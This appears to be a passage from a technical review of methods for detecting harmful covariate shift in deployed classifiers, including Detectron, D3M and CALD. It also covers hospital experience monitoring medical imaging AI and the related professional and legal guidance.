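Disagreement methods measure how strongly the old data determine the answers on new data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduced an early example, Detectron. It trains a small group of models to stay correct on old labelled data while disagreeing with the original classifier on new inputs. The models can't disagree often when the new inputs resemble the old ones, because doing so also tends to cause mistakes on the old data. They can disagree more freely on unfamiliar inputs, so Detectron raises an alarm when the disagreement rate is unusually high.

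A high rate means that the old data don't determine the answers on the new data, but the classifier's answers may still be right. For example, because sharp and blurred digits are easy to tell apart, a flexible model could learn to answer correctly on every sharp digit and contradict the classifier on every blurred one. Detectron would then raise an alarm even if the classifier got every blurred digit right. Restricting how much the models can change reduces this risk.

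Detectron also needs the training data and further training during monitoring. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, removed both requirements in June 2025 with a method called D3M. (Viet Nguyen is the first author of both the D3M and CALD papers.) D3M works as follows:

1. Train the classifier with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a distribution of possible logits for each input instead of a single set.
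2. Take a batch of old data that was not used for training. For each input, draw a set of logits, convert it to a confidence vector and pick a class at random with those probabilities.
3. Calculate how often the picked classes differ from the classifier's usual answers. Repeat the draw many times for the same batch and keep the highest rate.
4. Do the same for many other old batches to find the normal range.
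5. Raise an alarm if the highest rate for a new batch is above a chosen percentile of that range.

On any one draw, the chance that the picked class differs from the usual answer is one minus the confidence in that answer. D3M is therefore close to a test for falling confidence, and it can miss a classifier that has become confidently wrong. (A temperature setting also makes the confidence vectors more or less even before the classes are picked.)

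When there is no shift, the percentile sets the false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists flagging harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. No proof could cover every possible change in the labels, as the post office example shows.

D3M was tested on heart disease records and tissue images from different hospitals, and on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10. All three shifts lower accuracy. The table shows the percentage of trials in which D3M raised an alarm, at a significance level of 10 percent.

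| Detector | Heart, 10 records | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Tissue, 10 images | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 13 | 46 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9 | 27 | 24 | 5 | 42 | 69 |
| Detectron | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |

The two disagreement methods usually needed far fewer examples than the ordinary detectors. Detectron beat D3M in six of nine comparisons, including those with 20 examples. D3M's results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for 50 heart records.

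Operators need a detector to catch harmful shifts and to raise few alarms on harmless ones. To study a harmless shift, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on later half-years. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while the ordinary detectors raised more. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell clearly and all the detectors responded. These results are encouraging evidence that D3M can avoid false alarms on a natural harmless shift, but they come from a single hospital dataset.

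### CALD

CALD, published in November 2026, applies the disagreement idea to prior-fitted networks. These networks receive labelled rows of a table along with the new rows to classify, so they can handle a new task without changing their weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested two, TabPFN and TabICL, on tables, and on images and texts that other networks had converted into lists of features.

CALD briefly retrains the network's decoder, the part that turns representations into answers:

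1. Set aside 128 labelled old examples, called the anchor.
2. Record the network's answers on a batch of 128 unlabelled examples.
3. Train the decoder for 50 steps to give correct answers on the anchor while moving away from its recorded answers on the batch.
4. Measure the remaining loss on the anchor, then restore the original decoder.
5. Do this for 50 old batches and for the new one. Raise an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is among the lowest 5 percent of the old values.

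A low anchor loss triggers the alarm because it is a sign of an unfamiliar batch. On a familiar batch, moving away from the recorded answers also tends to worsen the answers on similar anchor examples, which keeps the anchor loss high. On an unfamiliar batch, this interference is weaker, so the anchor loss can fall further.

If the operator fixes all the settings in advance, the false-alarm rate without a shift is at most 5 percent plus 1/51, or about 7 percent, but there is no such limit on the alarm rate for harmless shifts. The theorem about power covers only severe shifts, for which the network's representations of the new data have almost nothing in common with those of the anchor. Its condition failed on all ten datasets that Nguyen and colleagues checked, including the forest data, where accuracy fell from 90 to 7 percent. The interference that the proof relies on was present on nine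 of the ten, so the explanation may be right even though the theorem doesn't guarantee detection on any of them.

CALD's results on the four tabular datasets described earlier show how hard it is to ignore harmless shifts. The table gives AUCs in percent for separating old batches from new ones, followed by how often CALD correctly raised no alarm on new batches. "Confidence" means the network's confidence in its own answer.

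| Dataset | Accuracy change, points | Neighbour distance, AUC | Confidence, AUC | CALD with TabPFN, AUC | CALD with TabICL, AUC | No alarm, TabPFN | No alarm, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | +2.3 | 100 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 8% | 0% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 70 | 0% | 76% |
| US census (Folktables) | −3.1 | 93 | 83 | 62 | 90 | 98% | 42% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2% | 0% |

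Neighbour distance, like the maximum mean discrepancy detector, had an AUC above 90 percent on every dataset. Confidence reached that level only on bank marketing. CALD usually gave no alarm in just two of the eight cases, and it almost always gave one for hospital readmission, where accuracy had improved.

Across the study's 14 datasets, CALD's advantage depends on the network. The table averages the published rates over seven harmless and seven harmful shifts. It includes GradOrth, which scores how far a new representation lies along the main directions of the old ones.

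| Method | No alarm on harmless shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 57% | 95% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| Confidence | 45% | 95% |
| BBSD | 47% | 88% |
| GradOrth | 64% | 76% |
| MMD on representations | 17% | 94% |

With TabICL, CALD detected as many harmful shifts as the confidence score and ignored somewhat more of the harmless ones. With TabPFN, it was no better overall than BBSD or GradOrth. Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate separately for each dataset and network, using data they knew to be shifted, which an operator can't do. Fixing the rate in advance barely changed the average AUC but made a large difference on some datasets.

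They then tried adding a confidence check to CALD with TabPFN and a fixed learning rate. The combined detector raises an alarm only if CALD does and average confidence has also fallen far enough. It raised no alarm on 83 percent of harmless batches, up from 50 percent for CALD alone, and detected 77 percent of harmful ones, down from 80 percent. But averaging the published results shows that the confidence check alone raised no alarm on 76 percent of harmless batches and detected 97 percent of harmful ones, beating CALD alone on both measures. The check failed on the bank data, where it raised an alarm on every batch, and an overconfident network could make it miss real harm.

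CALD is also slower, taking 8.4 seconds per batch with TabPFN on an H100 graphics processor, while none of the 15 ordinary scores took more than 0.7 seconds. On most datasets, 10 training steps gave an AUC close to that of the full 50.

No published work tests D3M or CALD on blurred digits. Since the blur hardly changes the confidence vectors, a check on average confidence would probably not flag the shift that MAGDiff detects. An operator who saw both results would have some reason to expect little harm, but would still need a few labels to rule out confident mistakes.

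### Is 4.84 points a small loss?

All of these results depend on which shifts Nguyen and colleagues call harmless. Their threshold of 4.84 points comes from a formula for sampling noise in a comparison of two measured accuracies, with N examples on each side:

√(ln(1/0.05)/N)

With N = 1,280, this gives a threshold of 4.84 points. That is the smallest loss distinguishable from chance under this cautious formula, and it does not reflect how much loss a user could accept. With 500 examples, the threshold would be 7.7 points, and a shift in online comments that lowered accuracy by 7.4 points would count as harmless. With 10,000, it would be 1.7 points, and four of the seven harmless shifts would count as harmful.

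On the bank data, accuracy fell from 90.2 to 85.9 percent, so the network made about 44 percent more mistakes. The drop is more than three standard errors by the usual formula for comparing two proportions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An alarm on these data could well be useful, although the study counts it as a mistake.

For a digit classifier with an accuracy of 98.6 percent, a loss of 4.84 points would raise the number of mistakes per 10,000 images from 140 to 624. Few operators would call that a small change. The hospital readmission data are a better example of a harmless shift that detectors respond to, because accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

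## What monitoring by accuracy alone misses in deployed systems

A deployed classifier's measured accuracy depends partly on when the labels arrive, which cases get them and how the operator averages the results, and any of these can keep the figure steady while the classifier gets worse. Accuracy is still worth tracking, because only labels can confirm that a shift has made a classifier worse. Most published examples come from medicine, especially radiology. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiology accounted for about 76 percent of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025.

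Many hospitals don't measure accuracy often. In the interviews for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewees from most institutions described ad hoc monitoring methods. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything, and that the first improvement was an annual check.

### Labels that arrive late or never

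*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how late labels affect the monitoring of a simulated classifier that assesses 300 people a day. The monitor raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, drops by more than 5 percent from its baseline. With immediate labels, the alarm came shortly after precision began to fall. With a one-week delay, it came several steps later, and with the delays typical of mental-health outcomes (months to years), it never came during the simulation. With a one-month delay, the classifier would assess about 9,000 people after a change before the first label from that period arrived.

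The same simulation also shows the risk of relying on unlabelled data alone. A second monitor measured how poorly five principal components described the new inputs. It never raised an alarm, although precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

In cancer screening, some correct labels arrive years after the prediction. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past screenings from five UK services. The UK screens women every three years, so the researchers followed each case for 39 months. Of the 2,001 cancers, 1,125 were found only after the original screening. The system's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flagged, was 91 percent for those found at the original screening and 54 percent for all of them. It flagged only about a quarter of the later cancers,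 some of which may not have been visible on the original mammogram. A monitor that uses only the early labels counts the later cancers the system missed as correct negatives and those it flagged as false alarms.

Other labels never arrive. If software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, nobody produces a second reading to compare with the software's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software calls normal. These sources show that labels can be late or missing, but they don't measure how often a deployed classifier gets worse unnoticed in the meantime.

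### Samples and labels that stop being reliable

Prompt labels can mislead too, if they come from the wrong cases. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, give an invented example of a hospital whose patients are 90 percent men. The hospital will not accept a triage tool if more than 10 percent of its alerts are wrong. Each month, staff check 90 alerts for men, of which 7 are wrong, and 10 alerts for women, of which 2 are wrong. The measured error is 9 percent. If the patient mix reverses but staff go on checking 90 men and 10 women, the measured error stays at 9 percent while the true figure rises to about 19 percent. (Kore and colleagues give 9.8 and 23 percent, which are roughly the ratios of wrong alerts to right ones.)

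The arithmetic is correct, but the case is hypothetical. A monitor on the inputs would detect the new mix of patients and prompt staff to change their sampling. Drawing a fresh random sample each month would avoid the problem.

Hospitals that need many labels often use software to extract them from radiologists' reports. Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can also alter these labels. Earlier research found that clinical notes about obese patients are more negative in tone, so a rise in the number of obese patients could affect the labels the software extracts. Kore and colleagues don't test this.

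There is some evidence of a similar problem when a hospital uses agreement between doctors and the software as a stand-in for accuracy. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), readers at two groups of UK hospitals accepted or rejected the output of commercial chest X-ray software in ten sessions over three months. Agreement showed no trend at one hospital group, but at the other it rose from about 70 to about 83 percent in the fitted model.

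The readers may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have begun to defer to it. Luis and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so they can't tell which happened. An operator who treats agreement as accuracy would see an improvement either way. The trend is also weak evidence about any individual reader, because none of the four readers' records crossed its control limit.

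### Chest X-rays in the first COVID-19 wave

Kore and colleagues' main experiment, published in February 2024, is the most direct comparison of accuracy monitoring and shift detection on real hospital data. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 patients at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The X-rays date from January 2016 to December 2020, a period that includes the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. A DenseNet-121 network predicted 14 findings for each X-ray, and software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports.

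Kore and colleagues tracked the classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, and also ran a detector that needs no labels. For each X-ray, the detector joined the classifier's 14 outputs to 512 features from an autoencoder, a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct X-rays. It then compared these numbers for old and new images using maximum mean discrepancy.

The average AUC stayed roughly stable through the first wave. The combined detector raised an alarm for the arrival of COVID-19 and another for the end of the wave, both late. The sampling scheme probably contributed to the delay. Each comparison used 500 images from each of two 30-day periods with a 30-day gap between them, and the researchers lengthened the periods when too few patients came in.

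COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the stable AUC shows only that the network still ranked X-rays well for the old findings, not that it coped with the new disease. A monitor can't measure accuracy on a class that its labels don't include. The researchers didn't correct their p-values for repeated tests, so a single alarm would be weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. But these alarms came around the time of a change that radiologists could see for themselves, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

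They also created artificial shifts by replacing between 5 and 50 percent of a random sample with X-rays from one group of patients. With 4,000 images on each side, the combined detector picked up the shift when 5 percent were replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, or for inpatients, it took 30 percent. This may be partly because young patients were only 6 percent of the population, so replacing 5 percent of the images nearly doubled their share, to about 11 percent. Replacing 30 percent with images of patients over 65 raised that group's share only from 62 to 73 percent. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the detector was better at detecting extra inpatients, who were common, than extra outpatients, who were rarer.

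Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers increased the share of men, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40 percent of the sample. The COVID-19 comparison used only 500 images, so the pandemic must have changed the X-rays far more than the extra men did. A small clinic could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

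BBSD, which uses only the classifier's outputs, was nearly as sensitive as the combined detector here, but in the experiments with blurred digits it needed many more images than MAGDiff. A change in the kinds of patients changes which diseases appear, and that changes the classifier's outputs. The autoencoder features came from a separate network, so this study doesn't test the classifier's own hidden layers.

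### Averages that hide a loss

When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of two hospital sites, every aggregate score they tested (AUC, precision, recall, F1 and Brier score) changed by less than 3 percent. They looked at why, and found that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed more for individual conditions. Averaging dilutes such changes. With 14 conditions, a 14-point fall in one condition's score alone lowers the average by one point.

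This is good evidence that averages can hide changes in single classes, but Kore and colleagues found the scores for individual classes very noisy and considered them tiring for staff to follow.

Averages over time or over patients can hide drops in performance. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) describes MedLog, a system that records every prediction along with its inputs and, where possible, the outcome. In a New York trial covering 791,319 patients over 244 days, the records showed that a model for predicting missed appointments did worse during severe weather. A single figure for the whole period would have averaged those days with the ordinary ones.

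A warning system in a Swiss intensive care unit gave patients lower risk scores as their last laboratory results grew older, even when they deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff couldn't see this problem at the bedside. To find it, the unit had to compare the scores in its records with the age of the data, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't separate recent results from old ones.

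### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

A classifier for one disease usually produces a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a case counts as positive. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, but more people score above the old threshold.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, tested a network on mammograms from three scanners absent from its training data. The AUC stayed similar, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases that the network clears) changed substantially.

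Ordinary accuracy can miss the problem as well. In the same study, a second network looked for cancer in tissue images from two new hospitals, with equal numbers of cancerous and healthy samples. With equal numbers, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a gain in one can cancel a loss in the other. The study's figures imply that accuracy was about 93 percent at both hospitals before and after the researchers corrected the balance between sensitivity and specificity, even though the kinds of mistakes changed.

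When a disease is rare, accuracy can even improve as the classifier becomes more dangerous. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have cancer, and a shift lowers the classifier's scores for all of them.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Healthy women recalled | 6% | 3% |
| Missed cancers | 8 | 32 |
| Unnecessary recalls | 595 | 298 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 96.7% |

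The number of missed cancers quadruples, but accuracy rises because the classifier recalls fewer of the many healthy women.

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites without letting it influence care. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older data. Yet at the two services that ran these sites, it would have recalled 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. The researchers attribute this to differences between the 2016 data they had used to set the threshold and the 2023 mammograms. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. They could act this soon because recall rates can be measured without cancer diagnoses.

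A software update can have a similar effect. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a site where an upgrade to the mammography machine's software tripled the AI system's recall rate, to nearly half of all screenings. A new threshold solved the problem. Roschewitz and colleagues simulated an update that made the images sharper, and it suddenly changed the balance of errors.

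The proposed correction uses no labels. It stretches and shifts the new scores until their distribution matches the old one, and about 250 new cases were enough. The method relies on the share of sick patients staying about the same. If the disease becomes more common, matching the distributions would remove a genuine rise in the scores.

### Shrinking margins and equipment faults

Margins can shrink for some time before accuracy falls noticeably. In the earlier example, margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 1. If dust on a lens lowers the mean by 0.2 each month, accuracy falls by 0.9 points in the first month, from 98.6 to 97.7 percent, and by 4.4 points in the sixth, from 88.5 to 84.1 percent. The mean margin falls by the same amount every month, so it gives a clearer early warning.

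None of the hospital studies here measured margins over time, so this remains an argument rather than a finding from working systems. It also applies only to gradual changes, because a sudden one, such as a cracked lens, lowers margins and accuracy together.

Changes in equipment can go unnoticed. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital care within a year. Noori and colleagues report that in mid-2023 a monitor on the model's inputs detected a shift in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. Staff traced the shift to a new testing kit that the laboratory had introduced in March.

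Clalit then simulated what would have happened without a correction. After 18 months, nearly 10 percent of patients would have had a risk score off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1 percent a score off by more than one point. Changes this small would probably not have affected a measure of accuracy. And because the model predicts a year ahead, complete outcomes for patients assessed in March 2023 didn't exist until March 2024. The input alarm came months earlier and led staff to a specific cause. Noori and colleagues note that the same kind of change in a more influential input could have mattered much more.

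Some faults prevent the classifier from running at all. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. One algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero after someone changed the text label that scanners attach to a series of images. The routing software no longer recognised the images and stopped sending them to the algorithm. An accuracy figure can't reveal this, because images without predictions don't count as mistakes.

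Another Mayo algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, began to crash on scans from new CT machines because the images were larger and the slices thinner. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The team changed the routing rules to exclude the problem scans while it developed a new model.

Image features can also reveal poor-quality images. Luis and colleagues converted 898 chest X-rays into features using RAD-DINO, a general network for chest X-rays, and looked for images far from the average. They flagged 78 and attributed 90 percent of these to real quality problems, most often poor positioning. A hospital can use this method without access to a commercial product's internals, but RAD-DINO may respond to different things in an image than the product does.

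None of these hospitals reported a blurred or faulty camera that left accuracy unchanged. The evidence for that case still comes from laboratory studies, such as the MAGDiff experiments and Badea and colleagues' work with altered X-rays.

### When a stable accuracy figure is enough

If an operator measures accuracy promptly, on a representative sample and separately for each important group, a shift that changes none of the results may need no action. Kore and colleagues, who favour drift detection, agree that when labels are timely and perfect, it can improve understanding of the model but adds nothing to safety.

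Extra alarms also take up staff time. Luis and colleagues set their threshold near the 90th percentile of the images' own scores, so it would flag almost a tenth of them even if nothing had changed. At a hospital that takes 300 chest X-rays a day, staff would have to review about 26. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement warns that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

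This objection is strong where correct answers arrive within hours, as they might for a machine that sorts parcels. It is weaker in hospitals, few of which can meet its conditions. Even with a label for every case, Kelly and colleagues had only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in their London trial. If a classifier detects 90 percent of them, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, and splitting the cancers by age or scanner widens it.

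An alarm can help an operator decide when to spend money on labels. Suppose a hospital labels 50 random X-rays every week and another 500 after each alarm. With four alarms a year, it labels 4,600 X-rays, compared with 26,000 if it labelled 500 every week. If accuracy is near 90 percent, 500 labels give a margin of about 2.7 points, which is small enough to detect a serious loss of accuracy but not a subtle one.

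The weekly sample is still necessary because some changes trigger no alarm, such as the loss of precision in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* or a change in the correct labels while the inputs stay the same. The extra 500 images should also be a random sample, not just the strangest ones.

### A layered arrangement

These signals can be used together if each triggers an action proportionate to what it reveals. The arrangement below combines practices from several hospitals with the detection methods described earlier.

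| Signal | First check | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing results or many failed runs | Routing, image format, software versions | Repair the fault and process the missed images |
| Representation or input alarm | Equipment, settings, source of the data, a few recent images | Repair the fault, then label a random sample if the cause is unclear |
| Output alarm, or an alarm from a method that estimates harm | Human review of current cases, recall rate, threshold | Adjust the threshold, have people check every answer, or suspend the classifier |
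| Labels that show a loss beyond the tolerance | Results for each group and each machine | Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the classifier |

A representation alarm is a good reason to inspect the equipment, which usually takes little time or money. Retraining the classifier or switching it off needs more evidence, because the shift in representations may not affect its answers.

A postal sorting office's camera might slip slightly out of focus. The representation monitor raises an alarm, but the classifier's outputs look normal. A technician compares recent images with older ones, notices the blur and refocuses the lens. If the new representations match the reference again, the office needs no new model. If the technician finds nothing, the office labels a random sample. Ruling out a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy could take several thousand labeled digits, but the classifier can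 keep running in the meantime. If the confidence vectors also begin to change, staff start checking addresses by hand without waiting for the labels.

After an intended change, such as a new camera, the operator has to record a new reference or the alarm will continue. If the operator also did this after every unexplained alarm, the monitor would treat each step of a gradual decline as normal. Before recording a new reference, the operator should use labels to check that the new conditions are acceptable.

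Sometimes an operator can compare old and new equipment directly. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* suggests scanning some tissue slides on both the old and new scanners and checking that the software gives the same answers. The slides are identical, so any disagreement comes from the equipment. The guide recommends a full new validation for a new scanner model and a smaller check for a replacement of the same model.

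The checks also need a schedule and someone responsible for them. At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues use automatic daily alerts for technical failures, weekly reviews of trends and a yearly review of each algorithm. Stanford Health Care goes further in linking measurements to decisions. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes plans that set out what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. IHI reports that some organisations assign each model to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist.

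The operator must also keep the records until the labels arrive. Luis and colleagues lost the raw monitoring data from one of their two sites because the platform deleted it after 30 days. When cancer labels take three years to arrive, a 30-day limit would make it impossible to match most outcomes to the original scores.

No study has tested this whole arrangement. Luis and colleagues didn't evaluate any corrective actions, and the Mayo and Stanford reports each describe practice at one institution without comparing it with a hospital that monitors only accuracy. The individual steps have worked in some cases, but nobody has measured how much harm the whole arrangement prevents or how many staff hours it takes.

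### Professional guidance and legal duties

In January 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). It recommends testing a model on the local population before use and monitoring it afterwards for drifts in accuracy.

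In more detailed guidance from March 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to put one person in charge of monitoring and to track how staff use the software, whether it processes all the relevant images and how accurate it is. It also asks them to watch for changes in the patient population and to take particular care after any update to the software or scanner. As an illustration, the College suggests that a rise in disagreement between radiologists and the software from 3 to 8 percent could prompt a review of the affected cases, but it leaves each department to set its own thresholds according to the risk.

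UK law divides the work between manufacturers and hospitals. The College says manufacturers must by law monitor their devices on the market. Since October 2024, providers have also had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and the year it was installed. Staff can use the inventory to check whether an alarm coincided with an update, though it doesn't detect drift itself.

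Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers the monitoring of high-risk AI systems after they reach the market. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a framework for hospitals and suppliers to apply it. Technical monitoring would cover input drift, output distributions, calibration and error rates. Clinical monitoring would cover missed diagnoses, results for subgroups and how often doctors override the software, and organisational monitoring would cover training and use outside the approved purpose. This list is the framework's interpretation of Article 72, not a legal requirement to run any particular test. The framework also recommends that purchase contracts state which duties belong to the supplier and which to the hospital.

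In the United States, Fang and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that many radiology systems were in use with limited ways to monitor their performance. They urged policymakers to consider requiring healthcare AI vendors to provide monitoring after deployment.
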